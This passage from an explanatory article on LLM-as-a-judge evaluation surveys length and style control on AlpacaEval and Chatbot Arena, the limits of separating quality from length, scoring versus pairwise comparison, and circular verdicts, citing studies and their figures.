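The length-controlled win rate is the average of these adjusted probabilities over all 805 instructions. The adjustment doesn't change the outputs or rerun the judge.

The adjusted figure still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 55% into 45%. Dubois and colleagues estimate instruction difficulty from all models together but fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.

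### Its results, and ways to game it

Length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate under the two verbosity instructions from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Models that wrote short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose outputs were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models that wrote more than the baseline fell eight places.

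The ranking also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a difference of that size could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favour longer outputs, so if removing the effect of length brings the judge's ranking closer to theirs, the judge had probably given length more weight than people do.

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate averages the results from two groups of instructions, those where the model's output is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

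| Method | Variation under verbosity instructions | Correlation with Arena | Points gained by truncating outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |

The last column comes from an attack on the corrections. The researchers cut GPT-4's outputs to a few characters, except where an output was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost all the outputs were now useless, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. But because the model lost when its outputs were short and won when they were normal length, the formula attributed the losses to length. The corrected win rate was 25.9% without the published method's penalty on large length coefficients, and 12.2% with it.

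Asking a model for more detail still raises its score a little after length control. Claude 2.1 gained five points this way, compared with almost nine without the control, though some of this gain may reflect better answers.

A model can also gain from features that the formula leaves out. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that models can rank higher on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena by exploiting a judge's liking for lists, links, bold text and emojis. In its experiments, biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to introduce a strong preference of this kind. Dubois and colleagues note that an evaluator could add terms for such features, but would have to identify them first.

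### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. They divide the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, so a 20-token difference gives 20/1020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

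Length had by far the largest effect of the four. When the formula included all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The new ranking doesn't show that the voters were wrong. Someone who votes for a long, well-organized answer may find it more useful. Style control estimates which model would win if the answers were similar in length and formatting, while the original ranking compares the models as they normally write. The controlled ranking may matter more to a developer who plans to set the length and format, and the original to someone who uses the model's default style.

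There is better evidence that formatting leads model judges to make mistakes. Soumik gave judges pairs of outputs with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time, which is close to the human average. Two annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

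Arena has since added emojis and the emotional tone of an answer to the style features in its method (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time in its own leaderboard of human votes (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025).

In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the organization whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May Arena added a term for each bias to the formula behind its text, vision, search and document rankings. A user's bug report, *Text style control is out of sync*, suggests that Arena still publishes a style-controlled text ranking.

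### Why comparisons alone can't separate quality from length

Both corrections use the verdicts to estimate how much a judge favours length. Xu and colleagues prove that this is impossible when every item has its own quality score and a fixed length. An item here is whatever gets a score, such as one output that the judge compares with many others.

Let each item have a quality *q* and a length *x*, and let *c* be the judge's taste for length. Leaving position aside, the formula for a comparison between items 1 and 2 is

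P(1 beats 2) = logistic(*q*₁ − *q*₂ + *c*(*x*₁ − *x*₂))

Now pick any number *k*. Add *k* times its length to every item's quality, and subtract *k* from the taste for length. The expression inside the parentheses becomes

(*q*₁ + *kx*₁) − (*q*₂ + *kx*₂) + (*c* − *k*)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The terms with *k* cancel, which leaves the original expression. Both sets of numbers therefore give the same probability for every pair, so no verdict can be evidence for one set over the other.

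Take three outputs with lengths of 0, 1 and 2 units above some minimum. One explanation of the verdicts is that the judge doesn't care about length and the longer outputs are better. Another is that the judge likes length and the longer outputs are worse:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for length, *c* | 0 | 1 |
| Quality of the short output | 0 | 0 |
| Quality of the medium output | 0.5 | −0.5 |
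| Quality of the long output | 1 | −1 |
| Medium beats short | 62% | 62% |
| Long beats medium | 62% | 62% |
| Long beats short | 73% | 73% |

The predictions match exactly, but the first explanation ranks the long output best and the second ranks it worst.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't help determine *c*. Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons in a pool from 240 to 6,320, and in all 48 pools every value of *c* they tried fitted the verdicts equally well, to four decimal places. The effect of position can be measured, though, because the same pair can be shown in both orders while its quality and length stay the same.

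Statistical software still returns an answer because it usually includes a prior, a mild preference for small numbers, which determines the result when the data can't. In effect, the prior treats quality as unrelated to length and counts any part of the scores that rises with length as bias. If the prior hardly restricts *c*, the estimate of *c* in the example is about 0.5, which makes all three outputs equally good. The verdicts support this third explanation no better than the other two.

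The assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated can still be right. It held for Xu and colleagues' factual answers because they added elaboration without regard to quality, which is why the correction helped Llama 3.1 8B find 82% of the best answers instead of 50%. In their simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and it did harm once the correlation passed a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setup.

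On two real datasets, correcting for length reduced the share of the best outputs found. The share fell from 52% to 43% on SummEval, where people give longer summaries higher scores, and from 58% to 52% on Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt. GPT-4 itself rewards detail, so the Nectar result shows only that the correction moved the scores away from GPT-4's ranking.

### Does the objection apply to AlpacaEval?

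The proof doesn't apply directly to AlpacaEval, because AlpacaEval scores models rather than single outputs. A model has one model term for all 805 instructions, but its output length varies between instructions.

If the earlier model, with a model term of 0.2, writes outputs as long as the baseline's on half the instructions and one standard deviation longer on the other half, it wins 55% of the first half and 69% of the second. A single model term can't produce both win rates, so if the instructions are equally difficult, the length term must account for the difference. In this case, the verdicts do determine the length coefficient.

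But they determine it only because the formula assumes that the model's outputs are equally good in both halves. The model may write more when there is more to say. If each output had its own quality score, the model could score 0.2 on the first half and 0.81 on the second, which would also give 55% and 69% even if the judge had no preference for length. The objection would then apply in full. The instruction term allows for differences in difficulty, but not for every reason a particular output might be both longer and better.

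The truncation attack breaks this assumption by deliberately shortening the bad outputs, so the formula attributes their poor results to length instead of quality.

The estimate also becomes unreliable if the difference in length between a model's outputs and the baseline's hardly varies across instructions. If every output is far longer than the baseline's, tanh is close to 1 on every instruction, and the length term acts like a constant added to the model term. The split of the effect between the two terms then depends largely on the penalty on the length coefficient.

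The same reasoning applies to style control on Arena, where a model's answers also vary in length from vote to vote. Li and colleagues acknowledge that something else could make an answer both longer and better, such as step-by-step reasoning on a hard question. Length control on AlpacaEval at least has some outside support, because it brought the ranking closer to people's votes. The verdicts alone could not have shown that the correction was an improvement.

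### The same content at two lengths

An evaluator can obtain the missing information by writing the same content in a short and a long version and having the judge compare them. The quality scores are then equal by design and cancel out:

P(long version wins) = logistic(*c* × length difference)

In the example with three outputs, the evaluator could rewrite the short output so that it is one unit longer and says nothing new. The longer version should win 50% of the time if the judge doesn't care about length and 73% if *c* is 1, so this comparison can distinguish the two explanations. The evaluator still has to show the versions in both orders so that position doesn't distort the result.

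Xu and colleagues tested this with four open judges. With eight pieces of content, the best and worst values of *c* in the range they examined differed by 10.8 in log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well a formula fits the data. With 40 pieces, the difference was 172.7. When they instead gave every version its own quality score, the difference was zero with both 8 and 40 pieces.

If rewriting an output to make it longer also makes it clearer, the longer version is better, and the evaluator will mistake the judge's correct preference for bias. The result applies only to the kind of padding tested, since judges that reward elaborate clauses may reject plain filler. An evaluator should therefore pad outputs the way real models do.

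### A few trusted labels

Another option is to have people, or a much stronger judge, compare a few pairs, and to apply the correction only if it improves agreement with their verdicts. Xu and colleagues simulated this rule 6,000 times for each number of labeled pairs. With five pairs, the rule wrongly applied the correction in two of the 6,000 simulations. With ten or more, it never did, but the simulations drew on only 60 pools, so the true rate could be as high as 6%.

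The rule is better at preventing harm than at capturing the correction's benefit. Where the correction would have helped, the rule turned it on 34% of the time with ten labeled pairs and 59% of the time with 40. With 40 pairs, the scores identified 76% of the best answers, compared with 85% when the correction was always on. Buying 40 labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, roughly ten times as much as the cheap judge's entire evaluation, but an evaluator can reuse the labels.

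Researchers can also use human labels to set the size of the correction. On the LLMBar pairs designed to mislead, Xu and colleagues used human verdicts to estimate how much weight to give GPT-4o-mini's preference for length and formatting. Its agreement with people rose from 58% to 86% on one set and from 63% to 80% on another. On the ordinary pairs, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%.

If the labelers also favor longer answers, however, correcting for length will seem to make the judge worse, even if it makes the verdicts more accurate.

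### A length limit set beforehand

An evaluator can also settle the question in advance by putting a length limit in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests leave the right length open. "Give me information about Coco Gauff," for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages, so a judge that prefers the longer answer isn't clearly wrong. Adding "The answer should be 300 words or less" makes length part of the task.

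One study added a length limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions. The limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer also served as the baseline. Outputs that exceeded the limit lost automatically. A model judge compared the other outputs with the baseline without seeing the limit.

Many models of the time failed on length alone:

| Model | Outputs over the limit | Win rate |
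|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% |

Llama 3 70B had the highest win rate of these models, partly because few of its answers exceeded the length limit and lost automatically. This ranking measures how well models follow the limit as well as how good their answers are. That suits an application with limited space, but an evaluator who cares only about quality may not want an excellent answer to lose for being one word too long.

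In that case, the evaluator can check the length and ask for revisions before the judge sees anything, as Zarei and colleagues did with their summaries. Asking for a length wasn't enough, since only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts and 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's were within 10% of the target. The automatic revision process allowed up to 100 drafts per summary, and only 4 of the 800 summaries reached that cap.

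A narrow range around a target length gives better control than an upper limit, under which the judge can still favour the longer of two outputs that comply. Even with a narrow range, the longer summary won 57% of the decided pairs. To find out whether the judge was influenced by the few extra words themselves or by the information they added, an evaluator would still need human verdicts or versions that differ in length but not in content.

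## Is comparing more reliable than scoring each output alone?

In single-output scoring, the judge gives each output a score, say from 1 to 10, and the output with the higher score wins. This avoids position bias because the judge never sees two outputs at once. A judge that compares outputs directly is usually better at picking up small differences, but it is also more easily swayed by irrelevant differences.

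### The case for comparing

Some differences become clear only when outputs are read side by side, as with the top-graded passages on foods high in iron that Clarke and colleagues describe. A judge comparing outputs also doesn't have to apply a scale consistently from the first output to the thousandth.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested both methods on people in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). In seven tasks, such as estimating distances between cities, one group gave numbers and another said which of two items was larger or better. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparison had fewer errors in every task. The gap was large for distances (17% against 46%) but small for advertising taglines (29% against 31%). Taglines have no correct score, so "error" there means disagreement between people. Comparing also took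 less time in every task, though people probably had fewer answers to give.

Comparing two outputs can give a different result from scoring each one and checking which score is higher. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) found the clearest evidence of this difference on the more subjective tasks, such as rating taglines.

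Model judges can also do better when they compare. *PersEvalBench* (2026) has 403 pairs in which one output makes appropriate use of what the model knows about the user and the other doesn't. Judges picked the right output 89.0% of the time when they compared the two. When they scored each output from 1 to 5, the right one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. The wrong output scored higher in only about 1%, so judges were less decisive when scoring but made fewer outright mistakes. Settling the ties by coin toss would have made scoring 81% accurate.

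### Does it matter which judge does the scoring?

Two judges may agree less about scores than about comparisons. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much of the variation in models' results reflects real differences between the models. More questions reduce the noise, but they can't remove one judge's particular liking for certain models. With a single judge, reliability therefore can't exceed

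variance between models / (variance between models + variance from the judge's likings)

For comparisons made in both orders, the ratio was 0.0801 / (0.0801 + 0.0011), or 0.986. For scores from 0 to 5, the ratio was between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the questions.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of judges. The scoring figures are for nine judges, including one that Anand chose because it was weak, while only four judges made the comparisons. With the six current judges alone, the limits for scoring rise to between 0.80 and 0.93. Comparing still does better, but by much less. The comparisons also had a position bias, with a model winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first.

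### The case against comparing

The most obvious objection to pairwise comparison is that it can require many more calls than scoring. *n* outputs form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which means 6 pairs for 4 outputs, 45 for 10 and 4,950 for 100. Scoring 100 outputs takes only 100 calls. If preferences never run in a circle, an efficient sorting method can order 100 outputs with about 540 comparisons.

An evaluator who wants to estimate quality often needs fewer comparisons than one who wants a verdict on every pair. If *n* scores are spread evenly over *d* items and each has noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared error per item is *d*σ²/*n*. Shah and colleagues prove that the error from *n* comparisons changes with *d* and *n* at the same rates. Comparing is therefore better if its noise is low enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise finds that the choice depends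 on each method's noise and the range of qualities, not on the number of items.

A second objection is that comparing magnifies minor differences. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times by each method. The judges regularly picked winners, although their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. But the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room on the scale to show a difference and may partly explain the small gaps.

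Finally, a comparison can't establish whether either output is good enough. A score can, but only if the judge's scale matches the one that matters. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used ratings from people with experience in the relevant occupation, who found 61.1% of AI outputs acceptable on a nine-point scale where 7 means usable without edits. Estimates of that share from 33 set-ups of model judges ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, even though most of the set-ups ordered the outputs better than chance.

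A judge can rank outputs correctly and still give every one the wrong score. In Lyu and Thompson's example, a worker gives five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The worker would accept three of the summaries, and the judge would accept none. An evaluator should calibrate a judge's scores against human ratings before using them to decide which outputs pass.

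### When style distracts the judge

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that comparing can be less reliable than scoring each output alone. It examines how a judge that should assess one criterion responds when an output has an appealing feature irrelevant to that criterion, such as an assertive tone, wordiness or flattery, the three features tested.

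One test used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to consider only whether an output followed those instructions, which a program could check. The other test used MT-Bench. Each judge first chose between two outputs, and a model then rewrote the loser in one of the three styles without changing its facts or correcting its errors. The judges switched to the rewritten output in about 35% of cases when comparing and 9% when scoring. The three styles were about equally effective.

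The table shows the switches on MT-Bench, averaged over the three styles, and the ties on pairs from the formatting test in which both outputs followed every instruction:

| Judge | Switches, comparing | Switches, scoring | Ties, comparing | Ties, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
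| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

All four judges are open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better overall. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because these models have a strong position bias and partly because GPT models had written or edited the outputs. The results may not hold for today's strongest judges.

A low rate of switching also doesn't prove good judgment, since a judge that gave every output a 5 would never switch. The two larger judges were therefore also tested on pairs in which one output followed all the formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. With either method, the judges usually identified the better output, especially when the other broke more instructions. When the worse output had an assertive tone, comparing became much less accurate, particularly with one or two broken instructions,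 while scoring stayed about as accurate as before.

The researchers also made the outputs of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive. These models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and less in one based on scores. But the ranking based on scores was less accurate even before this change, since it put GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, in the bottom three, below Alpaca-13B.

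The study supports scoring outputs individually rather than comparing them when the criterion is objective, such as formatting, at least with judges like those it used. It gives less reason to use scores to rank models on open-ended questions.

### Are frequent ties a sign of good judgment?

Scoring did well on the matched pairs and comparing did badly, because the right answer was a tie. Other judges also seem reluctant to call a tie when they compare. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people usually saw no difference in safety or truthfulness between two outputs. Judges called too few ties, and only one of the twelve beat a baseline that always gave the most common human verdict.

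But a coarse scale would produce the same ties. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges rate 15,406 outputs in several formats. Two outputs drawn at random got the same rating 50–58% of the time when the judge could only accept or reject, 24–30% on a scale from 1 to 5, and 10–14% on a scale from 0 to 100. The choice of judge made little difference. Judges mostly used multiples of five on the 0 to 100 scale, so its 101 possible scores worked like only about 7 to 12 equally used levels.

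An evaluator can find out which explanation is right by checking whether the scores also tie when one output is better. On the formatting test they mostly didn't, which suggests that the judges recognized equal outputs. In *PersEvalBench* the scores tied on more than a third of the pairs. Ties therefore seem trustworthy when the criterion is easy to check, but less so when the difference is subtle.

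### Ordinary and adversarial pairs

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the pairs. They used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary MT-Bench pairs and 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse output looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. The figures are agreement with the human verdicts:

| Judge | Ordinary, scoring | Ordinary, comparing | Adversarial, scoring | Adversarial, comparing |
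|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

On ordinary pairs, comparing was more reliable than scoring for every judge. Scoring did better on adversarial pairs, but its lead was 16 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge and only 2 with GPT-4o. Seeing the two outputs side by side seems much less likely to make a stronger judge favor the bad one.

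Scoring probably did poorly on ordinary pairs partly because the judges gave whole-number scores, which make a coarse scale. Jeong and colleagues also tried 358 chat pairs with finer scores, calculated from the probability of each number. GPT-4o then reached 90.2% by scoring and 93.9% by comparing, a gap of 4 points instead of 17. The pairs were also different, so the finer scores may not explain all of the improvement.

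In 64 of 100 cases where a judge picked the wrong adversarial output, the judge's explanation correctly described the flaw in that output. One user asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first output listed many applications, and the second described a robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 chose the first for its breadth, although the user had asked for one example.

Comparing is therefore a sensible default when the outputs come from ordinary use. If someone may have tuned them to impress the judge, scoring each output alone is safer, especially with a weak judge.

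### Choosing the best of several outputs

Developers often generate several outputs for one prompt and keep the one that a judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four outputs each. GPT-5 scored every output from 0 to 100, and its scores had a moderate correlation (0.47) with the reference scores. But picking the output with the highest score achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

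The overall correlation was misleading because much of it came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got good outputs from every model and others got poor ones, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds. That doesn't help with choosing between four outputs for the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. About two-thirds of the pairs also had tied scores. If four outputs are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, a random choice is worth 0.74 on average, and most of the benefit of having the best one is lost.

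When there were only two outputs to choose from, comparing them recovered much of the improvement that scoring had missed. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21% to 61%. Where the scores had tied but one output was better according to the reference, comparing agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't reflect.

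Comparing lost its advantage in a smaller test with four outputs per prompt and all six pairs compared. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26% of the possible improvement by scoring and 12% by comparing. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 80% by scoring and 69% by comparing. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 80% is hard to reconcile with its 21% in the main test, so these results are weak evidence against comparing, but they do show that success with two outputs may not carry over to four.

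A better judge can matter as much as the method. On 500 of the prompts, scoring achieved 69% of the possible improvement with GPT-5.2 and 19% with Llama 3.3 70B. An evaluator should therefore test a judge on the choice it will make, between similar outputs for the same prompt. Adding obviously bad outputs to the test raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making the judge better at the hard choices.

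### What a preference leaves out

You can work out a preference from scores on separate criteria, but not the other way around. Suppose a rubric has three pass-or-fail criteria, worth 4, 2 and 1 points. Output X passes only the first and gets 4 points, while output Y passes the other two and gets 3. X is better by this rubric, but someone told only that X is better wouldn't know that it fails two criteria.

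A verdict of "X" alone would fit 28 of the 64 possible combinations of passes and fails. X might pass every criterion, or only the least important one while Y passes none. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a single comparison doesn't reveal which aspects of an output are right or wrong. A developer needs that information to fix the output.

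Combining many comparisons can recover part of the missing information, but Bradley–Terry scores are only relative, so they don't show which outputs are acceptable. To find out, an evaluator could add an output that people consider just good enough and see which others beat it.

### Combining the two

Several methods try to get the benefits of both:

- **Separate notes, then a comparison.** Jeong and colleagues had the judge analyze each output alone before comparing them. On adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2%, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%. On ordinary pairs, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 67.2% to 64.1%.
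- **Scores from comparisons.** *From Weights to Words* (2026) compares outputs on one quality at a time, keeps only the verdicts that survive an order swap, and fits Bradley–Terry scores to them. This avoids a drifting scale but takes about 30 times as many calls as direct scoring.
- **Finer scores.** For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, the developers had a judge score over 6 million outputs from 1 to 5 and averaged the five numbers by their probabilities. This gives scores such as 3.72, which rarely tie. It works only if the evaluator can see the probabilities.
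- **Repeated scores.** In the best-of-several study, averaging five scores per output reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties didn't lead to a better choice.
- **Training on pairs.** Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, trained a small judge partly on pairs that differ mainly in whether they meet a criterion. They then used it to assess single outputs. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 87.9 to 90.4.

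A judge can also score several outputs side by side, but this can distort the scale. Lyu and Thompson found that one trained judge ordered outputs better this way, while its average scores for tasks and occupations moved further from the workers' averages. They had also changed other parts of the prompt, so seeing the outputs together may not have caused either change.

### Which method suits which task?

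| Task | Method |
|---|---|
| Choose between two similar outputs | Compare them in both orders |
| Find out which of two models people would prefer | Compare their outputs, with each model first equally often |
| Decide whether an output is good enough to use | Score it on a scale calibrated against human ratings |
| Grade student work or explain what to improve | Score each criterion separately |
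| Check a clear rule, such as a format | Use a program if possible, otherwise score |
| Judge outputs that may be designed to impress | Score them, or write separate notes before comparing |
| Choose the best of several outputs | Try both methods on a sample |

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) also lists reward modeling among the tasks that need scores, although developers often train reward models on comparisons, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

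For filtering large amounts of training data, scoring takes less compute than comparing and may work just as well. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models, most of them on data that a judge had selected by scoring or comparing. Several of these selections produced clearly better models than random selection did, but no method reliably beat the others. The experiment could have missed small differences.

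When the choice isn't obvious, Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few examples with known answers and measuring how noisy each one is. Comparing is worth the extra effort only if it produces few enough errors on the kind of outputs the evaluator has.

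## Do pairwise verdicts add up to a ranking?

Scores always put outputs in some order, because numbers have an order. Pairwise verdicts do so only if they are transitive, meaning that whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z. If Z beats X instead, the verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all three.

A judge can produce a circle without making a mistake. Here are three replies to the customer who wants a refund on faulty headphones after 40 days, from the store that gives refunds for 30 days and then free repairs or replacements:

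- **X:** "Sorry about this. Refunds end after 30 days, but your headphones are under warranty for a year, so we will repair or replace them free."
- **Y:** "Refunds end after 30 days. We can repair them for $10."
- **Z:** "I'm so sorry, and thank you for telling us! We'll gladly refund you in full."

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y, which is wrong about the charge | Z, which promises a refund the store doesn't give |
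| Brevity | Y (11 words) | Z (15 words) | X (25 words) |
| Tone | Z | X | Y |

Suppose the judge picks whichever of two replies is better on more criteria. X beats Y on accuracy and tone, Y beats Z on accuracy and brevity, and Z beats X on brevity and tone. Whichever reply the judge chooses, another one beats it by two criteria to one. The small models that Pan and colleagues tested chose this way when criteria conflicted.

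The circle arises because counting wins ignores how large each win is. If a judge scores each reply on each criterion and adds the scores with fixed weights, each reply gets a single number, and ranking by that number can't produce a circle. A strict order of priority among the criteria, such as accuracy first, also prevents one. But the judge has to apply the same weights or priorities to every pair, rather than favor whichever criterion stands out in that pair.

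*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry formula can't represent a circle, because it gives each reply a single score. Fitted to these three verdicts, the formula gives all three replies the same score, because each has one win and one loss. It then predicts that X beats Y half the time, although this judge would pick X every time.

### Condorcet's paradox

The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, found the same problem in elections. Suppose a third of voters rank three candidates X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. In the headphones example, the three criteria take the place of the voters.

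Votes from many people can therefore run in a circle even if no single person's preferences do. Three outputs can be ranked in six ways, and a group can divide among those rankings in any proportions. In a simulation, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) found that about 6% of the possible mixes produce a circle. Real groups don't divide at random, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often circles occur in practice.

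The paradox may also occur within a single model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a language model as a collection of perspectives, each with its own consistent ranking, and attributes circles to combining those rankings. On this view, the circles aren't due to noise, so repeating the question wouldn't remove them.

### Circles from chance and from position

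Other circles come from noise. Without ties, three pairs have eight possible sets of verdicts, two of which are circles, so a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25% of the time. A judge that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three outputs, would still produce one about 13% of the time, because it would sometimes pick the weaker output.

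Position bias can also make verdicts circular. If the evaluator shows X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, a judge that always picks the first output will pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

An evaluator can usually tell these causes apart by repeating the comparisons. Averaging over enough repeated calls removes circles caused by chance, and swapping the order of the two outputs turns circles caused by position into ties, but neither removes circles caused by the criteria.

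The number of circles among *n* outputs depends only on how many wins each output has. In a triple without a circle, exactly one output beats the other two. An output with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples, so

circles = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − the sum of *s*(*s* − 1)/2 over all outputs

Five outputs form ten triples. If each output is compared with every other and they have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the output with four wins beats both others in six triples, and each output with two wins does so in one. That accounts for 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 triples. The remaining two are circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Five outputs can have at most five circles, so the statisticians Kendall and Smith's "coefficient of consistency" is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A coefficient of 1 means there are no circles.

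In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) applied this coefficient to models that ranked homeless households for housing services and emergency patients for treatment. They warn that a judge's rankings must also be stable from one run to the next, since a judge that invented a new random order each time would never produce a circle. In their experiments, Llama had the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable.

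### Hard and soft violations on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares every model with one baseline, so its ranking relies on transitivity. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption with 20 models and two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge saw every pair of outputs twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. They used two measures:

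- **Hard non-transitivity** is the share of instructions on which the verdicts on three models' outputs contradict one another. An average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie.
- **Soft non-transitivity** is how far the probability for each pair lies from what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the other two pairs. If X beats Y with probability 0.73 and Y beats Z with 0.73, X should beat Z with 0.88. A value of 0.60 would not make a circle, but it would add to this measure.

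This table shows the hard measure for four sets of three models, first with the tie rule and then without it:

| Models | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One well ahead of two close ones | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close ones well ahead of a third | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
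| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The main results are 4–8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 21–23% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of these cases involve a tie, such as X beating Y while both tie with Z, although the results are sometimes described as rates of circles. Full circles average 1.3% for both judges in the columns without ties.

GPT-3.5 Turbo often favored the same position in both orders, which puts the average probability close to 0.5, so it produced many more ties than GPT-4 Turbo but no more circles. The low rate of circles doesn't make it a good judge, because a judge that always picked the longer output would never produce a circle. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for length, decided many of its remaining verdicts.

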